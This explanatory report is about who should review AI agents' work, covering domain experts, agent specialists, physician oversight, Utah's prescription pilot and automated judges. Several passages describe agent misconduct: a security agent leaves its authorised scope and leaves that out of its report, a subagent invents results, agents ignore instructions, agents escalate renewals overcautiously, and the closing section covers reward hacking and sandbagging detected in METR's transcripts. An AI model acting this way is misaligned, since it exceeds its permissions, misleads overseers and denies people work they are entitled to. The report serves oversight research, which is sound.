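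The maintainers read finished code without seeing the trajectories. The study therefore shows that people who uphold a standard find violations that tests miss, but not how well they would review an agent's steps.

### Law, insurance and finance

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI agents that evaluate other AI systems, says the difficulty in law is that plausible verdicts may miss opposing arguments. Suppose an agent advises that a tenant can end a lease early and cites three genuine cases, but doesn't mention a later decision it opened at step 9 that went the other way. Anyone with the trajectory can find the omission by comparing the cases the agent opened with those it cited, but it takes a lawyer to judge whether the decision matters, since it may only concern commercial leases. If the agent never searched for contrary decisions, no step in the trajectory will show one, and the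 reviewer has to know or suspect that one exists.

In insurance, a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses is likely to complain, but one who gets $500 too much probably won't. An insurer that relies on complaints to judge its agent will mostly hear about mistakes that hurt customers. The claims handlers who review runs should therefore read plenty of claims that the agent paid.

For finance, *Agent-as-a-Judge* names invented facts and outdated information as risks, and describes a proposal to audit trajectories for both. Suppose an agent values a company and does every calculation correctly, but takes the number of shares from the last annual accounts, and the company has issued new shares since. A careful reader could see that the figure is old, because the trajectory shows which document the agent opened and when the company published it. An analyst who follows the company would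 already know that the number has changed.

### Security

The case for having an agent specialist as the reviewer is strongest in security. Suppose a company lets an agent look for weaknesses on three of its servers. The agent finds a password on one of them and uses it to log in to a supplier's server. Its report describes a real and serious weakness but doesn't mention the supplier. A reviewer who compares the addresses in the tool calls with the three in the agreed scope can see that the agent went outside it, even if the reviewer doesn't know how to break into a server.

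A security tester still needs to judge whether the weakness is as serious as the agent claims and whether a quieter method would have proved it. Only a system's owner can give permission to test it, so the company can't approve the login to the supplier's server afterwards, even if the result was useful.

### Research and the original authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on scientific research by having researchers grade its answer to a question they had spent months on themselves. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate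 because the data has changed.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, and rented processors for its experiments. It could search the web, but the authors' answers were not yet public. The authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to the conference.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. Viet Nguyen, an author of the paper on tabular data, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and then concluded that no such signal could work, "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality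 traits, found its choice of methods bizarre and thought the results came from decisions the agent had made after seeing the data.

The agents had also submitted their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same faults. However, the AI reviewers listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, whereas the authors knew which were fatal. The agents responded to the AI reviews by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have got the same result.

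The graders were not independent. They were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The sample was only two papers, and although a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failings, the team has still tested only two questions. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit and the organisers would have rejected them before any expert read them.

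### One expert, a panel or a pair

A single lead expert is the simplest arrangement, because one person decides what the rubric means, answers for the decisions and can work quickly. But nobody can tell the expert's standards from the expert's habits. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted. METR attributes part of this to subjective judgement, but standards may also have risen since, and the usual checks were missing. The study can't separate these causes because METR split the scikit-learn changes between two maintainers instead of giving both the same ones.

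A panel can reveal disagreement, but its effect on decisions depends on how it votes. Suppose each reviewer accepts sound work 68% of the time, independently of the others. If all three reviewers must agree, they will accept sound work only 0.68³, or 31%, of the time. If two of the three are enough, they will accept it 0.68³ + 3 × 0.68² × 0.32, or 76%, of the time. Real reviewers are not independent, because the same unusual feature may put all of them off, so a majority vote would help less than this calculation suggests, and it costs three times as much as a single review.

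Panels can disagree with each other too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers. Rerunning the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Pairing a domain expert with an agent specialist adds a kind of knowledge that a larger panel of domain experts would lack. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which comes close to this arrangement, a separate group read the agents' logs. They found that one agent had put an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. They also found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before the final draft. The agents also ignored instructions. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled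 on a method after five hours.

The authors reviewed the finished papers, where the access token and the false results did not appear. They might have noticed these problems in the logs, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of reader. Still, expert review of the output missed problems that the organisation running the agent would want to know about.

Specialists can also be wrong about agents. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy what they expected. Nine of the 11 who answered predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and seven of 11 predicted that the agents would manipulate or cherry-pick results. The agents solved all but one of their technical problems, and the log readers found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better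 conclusion. Specialists have to keep reading current runs because their knowledge of last year's agents goes out of date.

A sensible arrangement for the insurer would be for a claims handler and an agent specialist to read the first few hundred runs separately, then compare findings. The specialist can turn much of what they find into automated checks. After that, one handler could review most claims and call in the specialist when something in the tool calls looks odd. A panel is worthwhile when experts disagree about the standard itself or when a mistake would be very hard to undo.

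### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design those the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

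The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to give oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, which makes later review possible. These articles cover most of what a competent reviewer needs, but they don't say what competence means in a given industry, require reviewers to be independent of the builder, or require anyone to read whole trajectories.

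According to an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart to show that a reviewer has the required authority and assume that it is enough. The chart can show that a claims handler reports to the head of claims, but it does not show whether she has ever stopped a payment.

Article 14 requires two reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

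None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law dated 8 July 2026, sets their start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

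The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex III* lists credit scoring, risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and AI that helps judges research and apply the law. It doesn't list agents that settle home insurance claims, write software or advise a law firm's clients. So for much of the work compared above, the choice of reviewer will depend on professional rules, contracts and the organisation's judgement.

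Arizona's law is much narrower and took effect after 30 June 2026. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), a health insurer's medical director must individually review a denial before the insurer refuses a provider's claim on the ground of medical necessity or directly denies prior authorisation, which is advance approval for a treatment. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

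The Act never mentions AI, although the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents it as a law against using AI as the final decision-maker. An earlier House version would have barred insurers from using artificial intelligence to deny a claim or prior authorisation, but the legislature dropped that wording. An insurer may therefore still use an agent to recommend a denial, and the duty applies equally if the recommendation comes from a nurse or a spreadsheet.

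The law also leaves gaps. It doesn't cover approvals, or denials that don't involve medical necessity. It sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require the director to be a specialist in the patient's condition or to see how an agent reached its recommendation. A director who reads only the agent's summary may exercise independent judgement, but only on facts that the agent selected. Arizona does make clear who is responsible for a denial. Existing law already required the medical director who made the decision to sign it, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives.

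### Cost and the supply of reviewers

Expert review can cost more than the work under review. The two agents in the research study each used roughly $1,000 to $1,200 of their $3,000 in credit, not counting the rented processors. Kirgis and colleagues write that they could study only two papers because grading at this depth takes an expert days. At an assumed $100 an hour, two eight-hour days of grading would cost $1,600.

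Review looks more affordable for routine work. Suppose the insurer's agent settles 1,000 claims a month, a careful review takes 15 minutes and a handler costs $60 an hour. Reviewing every claim takes 250 hours and costs $15,000, or $15 a claim. If the agent saves 45 minutes of a handler's time on each claim, worth $45, review costs a third of that saving. The organisation can reduce this cost by giving experts only the questions that need them, and not checks such as counting a paper's pages or confirming that a tool call stayed within its permissions.

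Securing a supply of experienced people is harder. Claims handlers learn to recognise a suspicious invoice by settling hundreds of ordinary claims, and insurers are likely to give that work to agents first.

Suppose the insurer needs ten reviewers, each with at least four years' experience, and one leaves every year. Each replacement has to be a trainee who has just completed four years. If half of all trainees leave before then, the insurer must hire two a year and will have about six in training. Suppose the agent then takes over the routine claims and the insurer stops hiring trainees. Nothing seems wrong for four years, because the existing trainees keep qualifying. After that there are no replacements. If a tenth of the remaining reviewers leave each year, about five will be left ten years after hiring stopped. Training new ones would then take another four years.

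The shortage would matter less if agents improved enough to need little review, but the insurer has to decide about trainees before it knows whether they will. It could also hire from competitors, unless they have all stopped training people.

Qualified reviewers can also become scarce when the amount of work grows. Kirgis and colleagues describe how submissions to AI conferences have outgrown the supply of qualified reviewers, so inexperienced researchers or people from other specialties now write some of the reviews.

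One remedy is to reserve a share of ordinary claims for trainees to settle without the agent, and to count the extra time as a cost of review. Another is to have trainees label the agent's runs alongside an experienced handler and discuss where their labels differ. This is cheaper, but a trainee who sees only finished runs never has to decide what to ask a customer next, and may get better at recognising the agent's usual behaviour than at spotting a bad claim. The insurer could train a few people each way, then have both groups review the same runs, including some with planted errors, to see which group finds more of the errors.

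## Physicians reviewing a consultation agent

Experienced physicians already oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, which gives medicine a model for reviewing an AI agent's work before it reaches a patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested such an arrangement at Google in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). The study is unusual because it used expert reviewers, gave them an interface designed for the task, and measured whether the reviewers' changes improved the output.

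The agent, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's medical system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). It interviews a patient by text chat but may not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, test or other step tailored to that patient. A second agent checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it, and can revise it up to three times. Once g-AMIE has enough information, it ends the conversation, and a third agent writes a clinical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. The patient gets no diagnosis until a physician has reviewed the case. Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight because the physician doesn't have to be present during the chat.

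### The clinician cockpit

Ten outpatient physicians with 6 to more than 30 years' experience helped design the review screen, which Google calls the clinician cockpit. In one-hour video calls, researchers asked them how they take over a patient from a colleague, then gave them 20 minutes to sketch the screen they would want. All ten preferred the SOAP note, a format they knew from their training. Its four parts are Subjective (the patient's own account), Objective (measurements such as temperature), Assessment (the possible diagnoses and the reasons for them) and Plan (tests, treatment and follow-up). All ten also wanted access to the conversation itself.

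The finished screen shows the patient's main complaint at the top, the transcript of the conversation on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript and a preset message that asks the patient to come for a follow-up consultation. Below the messages, the physician chooses whether to send the editable message or the preset one. If the note states that the patient has no chest pain, the physician can check the transcript to see whether g-AMIE asked about it.

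The cockpit doesn't show physicians the patient summary or the list of candidate diagnoses that g-AMIE keeps updating during the chat, so they see only part of the trajectory. They can check the note against the patient's words, but they can't see when or why g-AMIE dropped a diagnosis partway through.

After the study, seven of the overseeing physicians described using the screen. They liked the familiar format but found editing mentally demanding. They wanted bullet points in the Subjective part, which often appeared as one large paragraph. They also wanted choices at the end beyond the two offered, such as phoning the patient, ordering a blood test or calling an ambulance.

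### The test

Actors played patients in 60 written scenarios. Only half involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle under British guidance. Each actor played the same scenario three times: once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians worked under the same ban on giving advice and wrote their own notes and messages.

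Twenty other physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience and a background in supervision, then reviewed the cases in the cockpit. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had conducted the interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. Finally, 19 independent physicians, who were given the correct diagnosis and plan, rated both the original and edited versions of the notes and messages.

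| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld advice during the interview | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Put the correct condition first (graded by a language model) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer released the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Diagnoses improved after the overseer's edits | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

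Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. But the consultation times came from an earlier study, and the comparison leaves out the follow-up appointments that patients would need when the physician withheld the message.

### What the edits changed

The physicians' edits to g-AMIE's cases improved the quality of the diagnoses in 4 of 60 scenarios (6.7%), lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43 (71.7%). Independent raters judged the final decision appropriate in only half of the scenarios, though the human groups did worse, at 40.0% and 28.3%. In 43.3% of the g-AMIE scenarios, the raters thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately.

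The physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit g-AMIE's message in 45% of scenarios, and they often added a missing investigation or a warning to seek more urgent care.

Part of the explanation is that g-AMIE's diagnoses left little to improve. Its full list of possible diagnoses contained the correct one in 91.7% of scenarios, so only five lists lacked it. When work is already that good, even random changes tend to make it worse, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this regression towards the mean may account for some of the difference between the groups. It doesn't explain the results for the plans, which left a lot to add, since a language model found that they contained only 38.5% of the steps the scenarios called for. The edits improved the follow-up recommendations but generally made the choice of investigations worse.

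An edit that a rater disliked was also not necessarily a mistake, because some edits had purposes that the raters didn't share. Physicians shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting the justification for the diagnoses, and some wrote with billing or another clinician in mind. Nobody had trained the physicians for the task. The raters' verdicts are expert opinions too, and the HealthBench data showed that physicians often disagree about the same answer.

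The edits did help with factual errors. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and cited its supposed absence as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseeing physicians consistently corrected such invented or misremembered details, although this finding comes from the researchers' reading of the cases rather than a count.

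### Accountability without better accuracy

Under this arrangement, a licensed physician decides what the patient hears and can be held accountable for that decision. This is valuable even if the physician never improves a diagnosis, because the patient has someone to question and the agent can't act alone. But a hospital that also expects the physician's sign-off to make diagnoses more accurate needs separate evidence, and this study provides little.

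The insurer could make the same mistake with its claims agent. If a handler changes a fifth of the agent's decisions, her manager may conclude that review corrects errors in a fifth of claims. But some changes may be matters of taste, and others may make a right decision wrong. To check whether the changes are improvements, the insurer could keep both versions of each decision and have a second handler compare a sample without knowing which is which.

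The result may not apply to expert review in general. The patients were actors, and the workflow was new to everyone, which probably put the human groups at a particular disadvantage. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and are used to sharing it, so the ban on advice may have disrupted how they work. Vedadi and colleagues caution against using the comparison to judge how clinicians perform in practice. They also think training and a more realistic setting would improve the combined result. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old, and a better agent would leave reviewers fewer errors to find. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

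### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. The patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss with their physician.

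The safeguard also differed. A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger or became very distressed. Afterwards, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The clinician due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. They made remarks to patients three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. This is encouraging, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of stops could plausibly be as high as 3%. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people who needed emergency care, and the patients knew they were being watched.

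The second check, by the patient's own clinician, was less reliable. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits that took place, and in 16 of those (27%) they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some clinicians also disliked having to prepare for the same patient twice.

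AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. But in 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis. The clinicians in those cases may have read AMIE's list before deciding on a diagnosis, which could have raised the agreement. Independent physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

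Brodeur and colleagues also examined AMIE's reasoning text, which they had not given to the clinicians because of its length. AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on but was unrelated to whether AMIE was right, which is a good reason not to treat a confident tone as evidence. They conclude that showing physicians the reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. They didn't test this on physicians, and a reviewer might still use the reasoning to find a skipped step.

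The study doesn't settle the question g-AMIE raised, because nobody measured whether the supervisors' corrections improved the diagnoses. Live supervision saves no physician time, since it requires one physician for every chat.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Full review is expensive, so organisations often plan to reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an agent from Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The agent asks patients about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, then either authorises a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new treatment or handle controlled substances.

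The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of physician review. In the first, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews every renewal soon after it goes to the pharmacy. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. Moving to the next phase depends on the agent having been safe so far.

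Published accounts differ on how many cases physicians review. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, gives 250 patients for the first phase and the next 1,000 for the second. Fortune (2026) reported 250 renewals for each category of medication, followed by checks on 10% of later cases. The difference matters because 250 patients in total might include only a handful who take any particular drug.

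In an April 2026 letter, 11 of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and said the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the later phases, in which human review would become episodic.

Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97%.

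The 91% is the more useful figure because second physicians reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, which could raise the total but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the approved renewals and rejected 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the agent's recommendations. Before the pilot, Doctronic had reported that its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent care consultations, so that result was a poor guide to how often physicians would approve its renewals.

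Physicians also judged 31% of the agent's escalations overly cautious. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was content with this for now and wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, TechTarget reported. About three months after the launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

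All these reviews come from Doctronic's own physicians, who may be reluctant to find fault with their employer's product. The state has begun an independent review.

In the later phases, a physician's name on a prescription would also no longer mean that a physician had considered the case, which was the main thing sign-off ensured with g-AMIE. A Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber when the agent decides alone, according to Drug Topics (2026). Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division won't act against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, provided that the physician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Patients can still sue Doctronic.

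### When to reduce review

Finding no harmful cases in 250 independent renewals rules out only harm rates above about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence. If a share *p* of renewals is harmful, the chance of finding none in 250 is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. Doctronic's founders expect as many as tens of thousands of patients in the first year. At 20,000 renewals, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 harmful ones. A further 1,000 reviews with no harmful cases would lower the limit to about 0.24%, or 48 harmful renewals.

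The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every harmful renewal. If they notice only half, 250 apparently clean cases are compatible with a rate of about 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that the agent and its patients stay the same. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which escalations were overly cautious. That may well help patients, but the old agent's record doesn't establish that a less cautious one is safe, and physicians most need to check the renewals it newly approves.

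A sensible schedule would therefore count cases separately for each kind of drug, return to full review for any kind that a change to the agent affects, and state in advance which findings would also restore full review. The insurer could likewise reduce review of its claims agent's work on small burst pipe claims first, while still reading every claim for an unoccupied house.

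## What automated judges catch and miss

An organisation that no longer has people review every run can use an automated judge for the rest. It then needs to know which problems the judge finds, and published agreement figures are easy to misread.

### How a judge grades a trajectory

An automated judge for the claims agent would be a language model prompted with the insurer's rubric and the trajectory, and asked for a verdict in a fixed format that a program can process. Judges differ mainly in the input they are given and the output they must produce.

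*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that work with photos and screenshots, gives its judge the whole conversation, every tool call with its result, and all the images. Other judges get less information. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares several judge designs for agents that operate websites. One judge gets the agent's reasoning and actions with a picture of the last page, and another gets a second model's summary of how the pages changed.

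METR cuts long transcripts into chunks and repeats the first five messages in each chunk, so the judge always has the task. This works for a run of any length, but if the claims agent looks up the exclusions in one chunk and pays in the next, a judge that reads only the second chunk can't tell whether the agent made the required check.

An automated judge can output a pass or fail, a score, or a list of faults. METR's judge gives a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The judge in MM-ToolSandBox gives a pass or fail on each of five criteria, and a run must pass all five: completing the task, following instructions, using tools validly, causing no side effects and reporting accurate information.

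Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, have a judge grade every step on four qualities, each from 0 to 1, and combine the grades:

step score = goal × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × verification)

The "goal" score measures how well a step serves the task. It multiplies the combined score for everything else, so an efficient step towards the wrong goal scores close to zero. In one run, the agent had to find a university paper and work out the volume of a fish bag. It got the right answer, but its third step fetched an irrelevant page. The judge gave that step 0.3 for goal, 0.1 for efficiency, 0.2 for use of information and 0.5 for verification. The last three combine to 0.22, so the step scored 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.066. The run averaged 0.662 over six steps, just above the pass mark of 0.60.

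Each task has its own rubric. For a month-end sales reconciliation, the top band for verification requires the agent to confirm that the matched records and the exceptions add up to the total number of transactions. Experts wrote the rubrics for 40 of the 320 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest from those examples, and people checked them. The prompt instructs the judge not to let one overall impression decide all four grades.

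*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses six specialised judges to check such things as the agent's plan, tool calls and logic. Each judge must cite the step where it found a fault, so a human reviewer can go straight to it.

A judge can also give different answers to the same prompt, so some researchers run it several times and average the results. Jia and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same trajectories and found consistency scores from 0.63 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

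But repetition removes only random variation. If a judge is consistently wrong, asking it five times will mostly produce the same wrong score. The efficiency judge was the most consistent of the six, at 0.93, yet it matched the human score on only 36% of the 59 test trajectories, the lowest rate of all. Jia and colleagues suspect that it marked runs down for faults unrelated to efficiency.

### Rules that check the log

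Some requirements don't need a judge. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language for writing rules about the order and content of an agent's logged tool calls. It derives from linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about time. The rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation looks like this:

G(search → F cite)

G means "at every point in the run" and F means "at that point or later". The insurer could write a similar rule that forbids any payment before the agent has looked up the exclusions. A program applies the rule, gives the same answer every time, and can also block a payment that would break it. To score a whole run, the program adds up the weights of the broken rules, divides by the total weight of all the rules, and subtracts the result from 1.

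Such a rule can confirm that the agent opened the exclusions but not that it understood them. Elkoussy and Perez add that in real use, domain experts would have to write the rules, and that an agent can follow a bad procedure perfectly.

They also compared one of their rules with a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,917 usable trajectories. The trajectories came from three models answering 160 questions about where to find particular functions and classes in software projects. The rule required every file name, identifier and number in an answer to appear in something the agent's tools had returned. The judge checked whether the evidence in the trajectory supported every claim in the answer.

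The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of trajectories, which sounds respectable, but kappa was only 0.09. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. Those percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule accepts** | 47 | 354 | 401 |
| **Rule rejects** | 76 | 1,440 | 1,516 |
| **Total** | 123 | 1,794 | 1,917 |

Nearly all the agreement comes from the 1,440 answers that both methods rejected. If each method accepted answers at random at its own rate, the two would agree about 75% of the time. Of the 477 answers that at least one method accepted, both accepted only 47.

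The rule rejected about six in ten of the answers that the judge accepted. These counts don't support Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient, since such a judge would have accepted none of the answers that the rule rejected.

Without human labels, nobody can say which method was right more often. One known weakness of the rule is that it automatically passes an agent's refusal to answer, because a refusal contains no names or numbers to check. It may also reject a correct file path that the agent pieced together from two results.

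### How often judges agree with people

Ma and colleagues tested their judge on 100 trajectories. Three experts in the design of tool-using agents labelled every one without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the majority passed 44 and failed 56. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.78. The study compared four models as judges:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Kappa | Bad runs passed (of 56) | Good runs failed (of 44) |
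|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 87% | 0.74 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 2 | 18 |

Claude and Qwen have almost the same agreement and kappa, but Qwen passed five times as many bad runs and Claude failed four times as many good ones. Ma and colleagues chose Claude because they preferred to understate the agents' success. An insurer that pays out whatever the judge passes would probably make the same choice, but it would have to check more valid claims by hand.

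As with Mohammadi's judge, most of the Claude judge's flags would be wrong if bad claims were rare. If 50 of 1,000 claims were bad, its error rates would produce about 48 correct flags and 259 false ones, a precision of 16%. Its miss rate is also uncertain because the test included only 56 bad runs, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

The same study has a second judge, which checks whether the simulated user in each test behaved plausibly. The one human annotator found a problem in only ten of the 100 runs, so a judge that passed every run would have agreed with the annotator 90% of the time. The study's judge agreed on 77% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.14. It caught four of the ten problem runs and wrongly failed 17 of the other 90.

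ClawTrack reports the highest agreement between judge and humans of these studies. Three annotators, with backgrounds in software engineering, data analysis and compliance auditing, graded 50 steps from 25 tasks on the four qualities. The judge's kappa against their averaged scores was 0.851, compared with 0.874 among the annotators. The judge's agreement was lowest on verification, at 0.829, and Wu and colleagues note that people also differ over how much checking is enough.

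This is good evidence that a judge can apply a detailed rubric to a single step much as a person would. But 50 steps is a small sample, and the 200 pairs of scores are not independent, since each step supplies four. Wu and colleagues don't report how the scores were distributed, so readers can't tell how many of the 50 steps were bad. The annotators also used the same rubrics as the judge, so their agreement with it is evidence that the scoring is reliable, but not that the rubrics measure the right things.

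Most of the people in these studies are experts in agents or software. A judge's agreement with them is weak evidence that it would also agree with a claims handler or a physician about a problem that only someone in that profession would notice.

### Grading a run and finding the fault

AgentRewardBench is a larger test of pass and fail verdicts. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled 1,302 runs for success, side effects and pointless repetition. A second annotator also labelled some of the runs and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of those.

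Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges. Even for the most precise judge, only 70% of the runs it passed were successful. The figure for the official rule-based checks on the same tasks was 84%, but those checks passed only 56% of the runs that the experts considered successful, compared with 83% for the best judge. For example, a check that expected one particular phone listing would fail an agent that found a different but equally valid one.

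These judges ran on models such as GPT-4o and are now out of date. In the 2026 test by Ma and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet acted as the judge and passed 34 runs, of which 32 (94%) were good. This result alone doesn't show that judges have improved, because the tasks were different and the newer judge had a precise list of what each task required.

It is harder to say where a run went wrong. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked every error in 148 trajectories. They found 841, an average of more than five per trajectory, and 29% of the logged steps contained at least one. A model acting as judge then had to give each error's location and its category, from a list of more than 20. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. *TRAIL* is still used as a test, and *Holistic Evaluation and Failure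 Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines the score as the share of the judge's reported errors that match a human label in both location and category.

Jia and colleagues got much better results on part of the same data by dividing the work among six specialised judges. They used 58 of the 117 trajectories in which agents had researched questions on the web to develop the judges, and tested them on the other 59, which contained 281 known errors. Together the judges identified 95% of the errors and located 86%. A single judge with the original *TRAIL* prompt identified about 54% and located 31%, or 49% when it also had a description of how the agent system worked.

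The difference was largest for minor errors, of which the specialised judges found 81% and the single judge less than 30%. Using one prompt to look for every kind of error seems to make a judge focus on the most obvious ones.

The 86% can't be compared with *TRAIL*'s 11%, because Jia and colleagues counted the share of known errors that the judges found and didn't require them to assign the right category. The 95% also depends on how loosely a checker matches the judges' descriptions of errors to the annotators'. Human checkers credited the judge of tool calls with finding 96.9% of the errors in its area, but the figure fell to 78.6% when a language model did the checking.

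More importantly for a reviewer, the study doesn't show how often the judges raised false flags. It reports precision between 0.37 and 0.88 for the six judges, but its accuracy figures are consistent only if every count is limited to the 281 known errors. A "false positive" would then be a real error that belonged to a different judge. The insurer would also want to know how often the judges flag a step that has no error.

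### Looking for cheating

METR built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts, to find out whether judges can detect behaviour that would spoil its tests of AI models. The two kinds that matter most are reward hacking, where a model games the success test, and sandbagging, where it does badly on purpose. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand. They found 1,014 harmless and labelled some behaviour of interest in the other 1,676.

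The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimates that its researchers have time to handle a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs. At that false positive rate, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

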